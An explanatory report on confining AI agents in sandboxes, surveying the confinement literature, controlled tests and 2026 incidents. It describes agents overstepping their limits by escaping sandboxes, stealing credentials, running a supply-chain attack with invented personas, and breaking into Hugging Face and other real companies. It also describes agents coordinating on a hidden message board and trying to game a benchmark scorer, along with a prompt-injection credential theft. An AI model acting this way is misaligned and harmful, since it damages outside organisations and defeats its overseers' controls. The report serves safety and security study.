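Software outside the boundary can make the mistake instead of a person. In SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentator argues that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. The commentator's team presented seven such cases at the Black Hat security conference, all involving popular coding tools, in which a restricted agent interacted with trusted software outside its sandbox. The argument applies Lampson's transitivity rule to whatever reads the agent's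 output as well as whatever the agent calls.

A permitted service raises the same difficulty, as with Claude Cowork's approved domain. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the example of a gym agent whose permissions specified which address it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

The evaluator can still avoid judging an arbitrary program by releasing only a score or a fixed-format report, which keeps the program inside the sandbox. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires whoever wrote the program to supply a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule, such as never writing outside its folder. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one is routine, so even an untrusted agent could write it. However, the proof covers only the stated rule, and nobody knows how to write "this program harms no one" in a form that a computer can check.

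The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether an evaluator can confine a dangerous program. It matters more to a developer who wants to release the program from the sandbox and be certain it is safe.

### Confining an AI more capable than its keepers

Before any laboratory had an agent that could attack its sandbox, a small number of papers applied Lampson's confinement problem to machines more intelligent than people. Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, defined AI confinement as preventing unauthorised exchange of information through legitimate or covert channels. He proposed a protocol with graded levels of communication, and claimed only that it might delay harm from the machine while people benefited from it.

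Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They discussed isolating it physically, limiting its answers, and resetting it between questions so that it could not build up a plan over many conversations. They concluded that an oracle might well be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be dangerous.

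*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) comes closest to present practice because it covers how to test a system whose abilities and motives are unknown. It warned that some systems would have reasons to tamper with the test, copy themselves to the internet or persuade their operators to do something dangerous. OpenAI has since seen the first of these behaviors in models that tried to alter the records of their own runs.

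The last warning is the hardest to address. Lampson's masking condition requires the customer to determine everything that appears on a legitimate channel, but an evaluator who could determine a transcript's contents in advance would have no reason to read it. The condition therefore fails whenever a person learns something new from an AI, and that person may act on what the AI wrote.

*How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered*, a 2022 post from a research training programme, argues that each additional channel between safety researchers and a dangerous system carries some risk of manipulation, even when the channel is a tool for inspecting the model or one more researcher. The expected harm could exceed the scientific benefit. This is reasonable for the kind of system the post discusses, a general AI that already plans to escape. But it would be a mistake to read less of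 the transcripts from today's tests for this reason, given how much cheating OpenAI found in its own.

The best-known demonstration that a person might release a confined AI is weak evidence. In 2002 the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two text conversations, and both times the other player agreed to let him out. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the people who let him out, and a security team might not act as two volunteers in a game did.

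One proposal is to run an AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. This would close nearly every channel except the AI's output to whoever holds the key. The host would perform the same sequence of operations whatever the AI was computing, so their timing would reveal nothing, and only someone with the key could read the results. *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* argues that this requires so much extra computation that it is highly unlikely to be used on powerful AI in the coming years, if ever. It adds that social engineering would probably be the main way any box failed. The person with the key would still be exposed to whatever the AI wrote, even if the box were otherwise nearly perfect.

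### Green's question

The 2026 incidents turned the question of whether confinement can be complete into a practical dispute. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers agents that look for a way out, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face. He describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

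Defenders of sandboxing can reply that OpenAI's sandboxes were poor, and Green's own account contains evidence for this. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent post to the improvised message board and did nothing. When the company rebuilt the overloaded proxy in July, it did not fix a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison's (2026) running notes on sandboxing, thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks, given suitable attack software. In his view, the escape is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Coder's chief executive, whose company sells products in this field, similarly claims in TechRadar that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome.

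Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training reduces the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access, unless a hard limit caps it. Willison also prefers fixed limits outside the agent, and advises assuming that the agent's commands could do anything its process is permitted to do.

Earlier optimism depended less on confinement. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, from 2025, proposed giving agents limited power and supervising them much as organisations supervise employees. It did not claim that agents would do no harm. But supervisors can rely on an employee's fear of being caught, which has no obvious equivalent for thousands of short-lived agents, and OpenAI's slow response in May shows that noticing a violation does not guarantee stopping it.

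Some people doubt that ordinary sandboxes can be good enough. The tester whom Schneier quotes expected GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and reports that how often and how it did so removed all doubt. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, was interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). His group published designs in 2025 for new software and hardware to make escapes more difficult, when some people dismissed the threat as science fiction. He also notes that a sandbox's quality is hard to judge from outside because a company has reason to keep its design secret, although more reviewers would find more of its faults.

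Others attribute the problem to the model itself. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely read the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. That community expects alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities.

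Green also argues that instructions could spread between agents through channels the operators had permitted, even if every sandbox held perfectly. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package store, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green describes text that takes control of an agent and an agent that passes the text on as the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on such self-replicating instructions, although Green says nobody has seen such a worm in the wild.

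In a test, read-only packages and a fresh environment for every run remove most of this danger. Green's concern is more serious for personal assistants, which have to exchange email and documents to do their job. Sandboxing is therefore much closer to sufficient for a short, closed test than for an agent in everyday use. Large training runs fall in between because many agents share the same services for a long time.

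OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning combine alignment training, containment and monitoring, with alignment training as the first line of defence, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company says it is still working towards a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

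## Controlled tests of what models do under restriction and without it

The strength a sandbox needs depends partly on how often the model inside will try to get past its limits. Evaluators can estimate this by running a model many times on the same kind of task and counting the runs in which it does something harmful. In tests that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI ran in 2026, the share of such runs ranged from zero to 96%, largely because the tests counted different things under different conditions.

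### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI ran a test to compare a new cyber range, which is a simulated network for practice attacks, with an existing one. The test was not meant to measure rule-breaking. Seven models made 122 attempts in total, each in a virtual machine that isolated the agent from AISI's other systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

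On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the full set and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. It proposed a change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

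Mythos 5 therefore broke the rules in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. These percentages are less reliable than they seem because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so AISI could reasonably have counted far fewer actions.

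Mistakes in the test probably raised the numbers too. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the agent believe it had to go out of scope to solve the task, but some agents with correct instructions also broke the rules. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

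### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a test for this behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with a limit of 200 turns. Each scenario gave the tested model a difficult hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Most began with a compaction message, the summary that replaces earlier text when an agent's conversation grows too long. It listed failed attempts and didn't suggest a supply-chain attack. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

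Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote the output that each of the tested model's commands would have produced. No container ran the commands, and the websites, code repositories and maintainers existed only as text, so nothing the tested model did could affect a real system. The simulation avoided the harm that AISI had risked in July, but AISI could not learn from it whether a real maintainer would have accepted the malicious code.

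Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out the attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Souly and colleagues counted a run as an attack if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project. They consider the rates minimums for these scenarios because some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an earlier step. However, they designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and Astra sometimes justified an attack by citing signs that its surroundings were simulated.

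The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The standard version listed the networks that were in scope, which did not include the internet, but didn't explicitly forbid everything else. On the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. The Help Net Security headline fits those four runs better than the 29.2%. A rate of 8% after an explicit prohibition is still far too high for an evaluator to rely on instructions alone.

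Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of its runs on those ten scenarios. No person was there to answer, so the harness sent its standard reply, which told Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Evaluators could easily fix this by having the harness refuse such requests or stop the run.

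### Why the two AISI rates cannot be compared

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. Astra's rate was 29.2%, but the tests differ in almost every way that matters, so the figures don't show that such attacks became more than three times as common between July and September.

| | July runs | Astra simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare two cyber ranges | Provoke and count supply-chain attacks |
| Models | Seven, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Three from OpenAI |
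| Starting point | The beginning of a task | Usually partway through, after many failures |
| What counts | Any unsanctioned action on the internet | An attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project |
| What the agent could contact | The live internet | Text written by another model |

GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 1 run in 35 in July and 6.3% in the simulation. They can't show whether it behaved differently, because they count different actions and the July sample is small. Even if the 35 runs are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the July rate extends from below 0.1% to about 15%.

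### OpenAI's opposite ranking

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result, that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings against Astra, although the system card included them.

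Both rankings could be correct. Everyday programming work probably rarely combines a near-impossible goal with an open network, as AISI's scenarios did. Whether a model asks for permission may also matter, since neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever asked in AISI's test. A model that asks before overstepping will look safer when a person can say no than when a program always tells it to carry on. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

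### A deceptive request for credentials

In the February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, Claude followed a harmful instruction and sent out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction was hidden among routine setup steps in a prompt, ready to paste into Claude Code, that came in what looked like an ordinary email.

The true rate for that prompt is very likely at least 80%. The exercise used only one deceptive prompt, so it doesn't show the rate for others. But it exposes a general weakness in safeguards that judge a request by what the user seems to want. The user had entered this request, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

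To steal the credentials, Claude had to read them and then send them out. A file limit would have stopped it from reading them. An egress limit would have stopped it from sending them, even if they were already in the program's memory. Both limits would have held whatever the model intended, but this is an inference from how they work, because the 25 tries were run without them.

The protection depends on which limit is in place. Claude Code's own sandbox lets the agent read files, so its network block would have stopped this theft only at the sending stage. A user who then allowed a destination that accepts uploads could have made the theft possible again, as happened with Claude Cowork.

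### OpenAI's production harness

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. OpenAI normally evaluates research models with a short, generic system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. It compared this setup with the harness and system prompt of a commercial product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the commercial setup could reduce these attempts more than 100-fold.

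This effect is large but hard to interpret. OpenAI attributes it to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. AISI's extra sentence about scope suggests that wording alone may account for much of the effect.

A 100-fold reduction can also leave several attempts. If a model attacked outside systems in half its runs, the reduction would lower that to 0.5%, or four to five attempts in one pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks. That may be enough for a serious breach if the agents share a service, as they did in July, because one agent can pass its discoveries to the rest.

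OpenAI also applied its auto-review system, which uses another model to check actions that need extra permission before the agent takes them, to records of the July attack. OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But the agents in those records didn't face auto-review, so they had no chance to change their approach after a refusal.

Evaluators who want to measure a model's maximum ability have good reason to remove refusals and classifiers, but much less reason to remove instructions about scope. A model can use all its skill on the practice target even when its instructions forbid everything else. OpenAI's and AISI's results suggest that leaving those instructions vague makes a test more dangerous for little benefit.

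Task difficulty also seems to matter a great deal. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board. In AISI's July errors and its simulated scenarios, models likewise faced goals that seemed out of reach. A test with only short, solvable tasks could therefore miss the behaviour almost entirely.

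### Tests with the internet off

By December 2026 AISI had run a very hard cyber test, Zero Energy, without internet access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In July AISI had given agents internet access so that they could get tools, but Zero Energy shows that at least some demanding tests don't need it.

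This test also had a configuration error. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so AISI measured what they could do from inside the network, not whether they could break in. The error made the result harder to interpret, but it did not expose anyone else's computers because the internet was off. AISI also ran the range without human defenders and turned off one of Windows' security features, so the result is far from proving that the models could compromise a well-defended company's network.

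Blocking network access doesn't stop an agent from learning about its surroundings. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI also developed SandboxEscapeBench, introduced in March 2026, to measure whether agents can break out of their containers.

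### Applying a rate to another sandbox

A rate from one of these tests applies to the model, tasks, instructions and safeguards that were tested. Even under the same conditions, a few runs without a violation are weak evidence that a model will follow the rules. The five models that took no unsanctioned actions in July averaged about nine runs each. A model that broke the rules in 6% of runs would have a better than even chance of completing nine runs without breaking them.

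Even a low attack rate can make an attack likely over many runs. If Astra continued to attack in 4 of every 49 runs after the clearer instructions, the chance of at least one attack in 20 independent runs would be about 82%. The evaluator would still need a sandbox that could withstand an attack.

These rates can help a developer estimate how often a similar model might attack a sandbox, but not whether the sandbox would stop the attacks. In the July runs, no agent tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines or attack its internal systems, so the runs provide almost no evidence of how secure those machines were. The Astra simulation provides no such evidence, because the model's commands never ran on a computer it could have escaped from.

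## Reported incidents in which tests reached real systems

Controlled tests can measure how often a model attacks, but most public evidence on whether sandboxes contain models comes from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents bypassed working restrictions after staff had seen signs of trouble. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did.

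### Blocked tasks and shared notes at OpenAI

The OpenAI incident began with impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May 2026 an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried to make the package proxy fetch outside material for it. This failed, but the attempt left a file on the proxy.

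Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It left a note on the proxy that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own.

OpenAI intended these agents to work alone. Each had its own container, but they all used the same proxy with the same credential, and an agent could read what others had stored there. The agents therefore didn't need to exploit a software flaw to communicate through the message board.

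By 26 May, agents had used information on the board to help find a flaw that let them reach the whole internet through the proxy. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload, which had permission to use the internet through WebCache, found six publicly exposed Hugging Face access tokens. They used the tokens to create the repository mentioned earlier, then built a relay on Hugging Face's servers that forwarded their requests to other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion, but its agents were misusing another company's service more than six weeks earlier, through a connection OpenAI had provided.

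Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. That was a chance to stop the activity while it was still small. In early July, the leaders of OpenAI's security response still did not know the board existed.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another unknown flaw and became administrators of the proxy. The next day a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and correctly concluded, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and to reach other systems. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents kept control of the proxy for another week.

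### When the probing began

Green writes that the agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April, but the timeline in the post he cites, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), starts on 12 May. OpenAI published that post on 26 August, the same day as its technical report, so the post isn't a later correction.

The April date probably comes from a table in the technical report, which lists 20 April as the first known time agents wrote a file of their own to the proxy. Writing a file there doesn't show that an agent was looking for the internet. The earliest attempt that OpenAI describes, on 8 May, failed, and the earliest success through the proxy came on 26 May. April is therefore a fair date for the first unintended use of the proxy, but too early for the search that Green describes.

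OpenAI's two accounts also differ on when it rebuilt the proxy. The post lists the rebuild under 8 July, while the technical report has the new proxy online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The earlier time fits better, because OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

### An outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the proxy unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user, unauthorised package stores and added code that could run commands. They took the proxy offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. When OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, it removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and limited the kinds of request agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the software behind the proxy.

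These were sensible repairs after an ordinary break-in, and they also happened to wipe the message board. But the new proxy could still connect to the internet and still served many sandboxes at once. If the responders had known what their colleagues saw in May and June, they would have had good reason to keep the evaluations off until someone understood why agents were attacking the proxy.

Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. Later that day, agents running OpenAI's internal research model set up a new message board, a habit that training had probably reinforced.

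On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes and took full control of the virtual machines around them. One then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent got out through the proxy instead. The block provided a second layer of defence after the sandbox failed, but it did not close the proxy route.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this behaviour, so the retrospective test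 was probably easier than the real situation. A page would also have helped only if the person who received it stopped the run, which nobody did in June.

### The intrusion and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used stolen credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get deeper into its systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging service. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together) in less than 13 hours.

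By this stage, the agents mostly faced other companies' restrictions, some of which worked. For example, one agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for further attacks, but never escaped that customer's container.

OpenAI still had opportunities to notice. On 12 July, for instance, an agent used the proxy to bring a 731-megabyte private file into OpenAI's research environment, a week before the alert that led to the discovery.

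Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the proxy's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and broke out of a container to control the machine running it. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. The match suggested that both companies were investigating the same event.

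Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists as a main finding that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* goes further and says the agents hacked for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. That account is too generous to OpenAI, because some of its staff had seen the message board in May and others had correctly explained the network scan in June.

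### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluations had launched tens of thousands of agents, the great majority of which never used the board.

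Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could trick it, although many accounts describe the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates the secret strings that count as proof of success, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. However, they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

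OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have submitted their strings immediately. Breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope but expected it to help the group's research into cheating. One agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left.

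The group also developed a kind of management. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work.

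Once the agents could communicate, a flaw that one of them found was soon available to hundreds. A developer who tests a sandbox with one agent would therefore underestimate the danger.

The internal research model carried out most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, was also involved. In a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) puts its share at roughly 5%.

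### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the terms of METR's review. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and a list of seven questions, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and they had no access to the research model. METR's report therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but OpenAI is the only source for the account of the warnings in May and June and how staff handled them.

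OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong argued that such an arrangement should not be called independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter praised the researchers' work and wanted AI companies to give investigators the same kind of access as the US board that investigates transport accidents. Another commenter complained that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. A reader replied that OpenAI had at least invited the team back twice to fill gaps in its data.

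The team's analysis of the evidence had another weakness. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as admitting that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed any. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was credulity, since the AI analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning.

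The reported size of the message board is fairly reliable because OpenAI supplied a copy of its contents. The agents' motives are less certain, although the quoted reasoning supports the researchers' interpretation. Any errors a credulous analyst introduced would probably make the agents look better than they were.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular.

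In each test, Claude had to find a secret string hidden on another machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access but did not limit where Claude could search. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed. Claude used an ordinary connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to get out.

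The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, in an exercise whose fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

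Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. Claude had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.

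In the remaining incident, an internal research model could not reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real and unconnected to the exercise.

The prompt's false statement that Claude was offline seems to have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to explain away each sign that its targets were real. Evaluators should test the connection before telling a model that it is offline.

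The earliest incidents dated from April. Evidence had been in Anthropic's own records for up to three months, but no one had looked for it. When Anthropic did review its records, it found suspicious transcripts within a day and identified all three incidents a day later. It stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had detected the activity.

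Anthropic contrasts its case with OpenAI's by noting that it found the incidents itself, that its models used an open path, and that its newest model stopped when it realised that the target was real. It considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This is mostly fair, though OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. The newest model's behaviour is weak evidence of progress, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the three models faced different tasks. Mythos 5 tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could open an account, among other efforts, and Anthropic admits that going to such lengths fell short of how it wants Claude to behave.

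Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This doesn't give the failure rate of Anthropic's sandboxes, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the reviewed runs had a live connection, or in how many of those Claude had any reason to use it.

### Later cases at OpenAI, Google and Meta

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent used DNS lookups to contact a chatbot outside its sandbox. DNS lookups can carry much less data than a normal connection, but a chatbot can give useful advice in very few words. Green reports that OpenAI responded by pausing further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model. In June, OpenAI's staff had let a run continue after correctly diagnosing a network attack, which was a much larger breach.

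Green says, half-jokingly, that Google "coaxed" its Gemini model into "gently savaging some websites". The Indian Express says Meta and Anthropic have both reported rogue agents on a smaller scale than OpenAI's.

### Three kinds of failure

A boundary can fail because an agent defeats it, because nobody closed it, or because staff see a warning and don't act. Several of the cases combine these:

| Case | Restriction | Path left open | Kind of failure |
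|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board, May and June | Agents should work alone | Shared storage on the package proxy | Never closed; warnings not acted on |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face relay, May | Central controls on web access | A web service that also let agents publish | Never closed |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, July | No internet access | Unknown flaws in a proxy that was online | Defeated, after earlier warnings |
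| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | A statement in the prompt | A live internet connection | Never closed |
| AISI's 122 runs, July | Instructions about scope | Internet access that AISI had chosen to allow | Never closed |
| OpenAI's name lookups, September | No general internet access | A resolver that answered outside lookups | Disputed |

The September case could involve either a boundary that nobody had fully closed or one that the agent defeated. Diario TI blames a misconfigured resolver, which would suggest the first. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that got past a filter, which sounds more like the second. Both descriptions are consistent with a filter that had a gap in it.

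Google's case may not belong in any of these groups. "Coaxed" suggests that people led the model to the websites. If so, no barrier against the model had to fail. Meta's case is even harder to place because "rogue" describes only how an agent behaved, without indicating what barriers it faced.

More of these incidents happened because a path was left open than because an agent broke through a boundary. Preventing them takes much less work than building a better hypervisor, since someone only has to try the connection from inside the sandbox before the test starts.

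Missed warnings need yet another remedy, because OpenAI's tools and analysts both worked as they should on 27 June, but OpenAI had no rule that such a finding stops the run. It now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would very probably have ended the June run.

### Escape or faulty construction

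People who study these incidents disagree about whether the agents escaped or whether developers built bad tests.

OpenAI calls its case a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, as saying that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

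Others blame the test. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes Ben Bernstein, a manager at the security company Huntress, who thinks researchers essentially triggered the incident by setting roughly 200 impossible tasks. A commenter on LessWrong argues this more fully, saying that agents in ExploitGym were told to hack and warned that only the intended method would count, and that many were given targets that could not be hacked that way. The commenter cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible, and wants developers to retire the benchmark.

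Some critics also suspect that the word "escape" is good publicity. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A story about a model clever enough to escape its sandbox can advertise the model and draw attention away from the people who built the sandbox.

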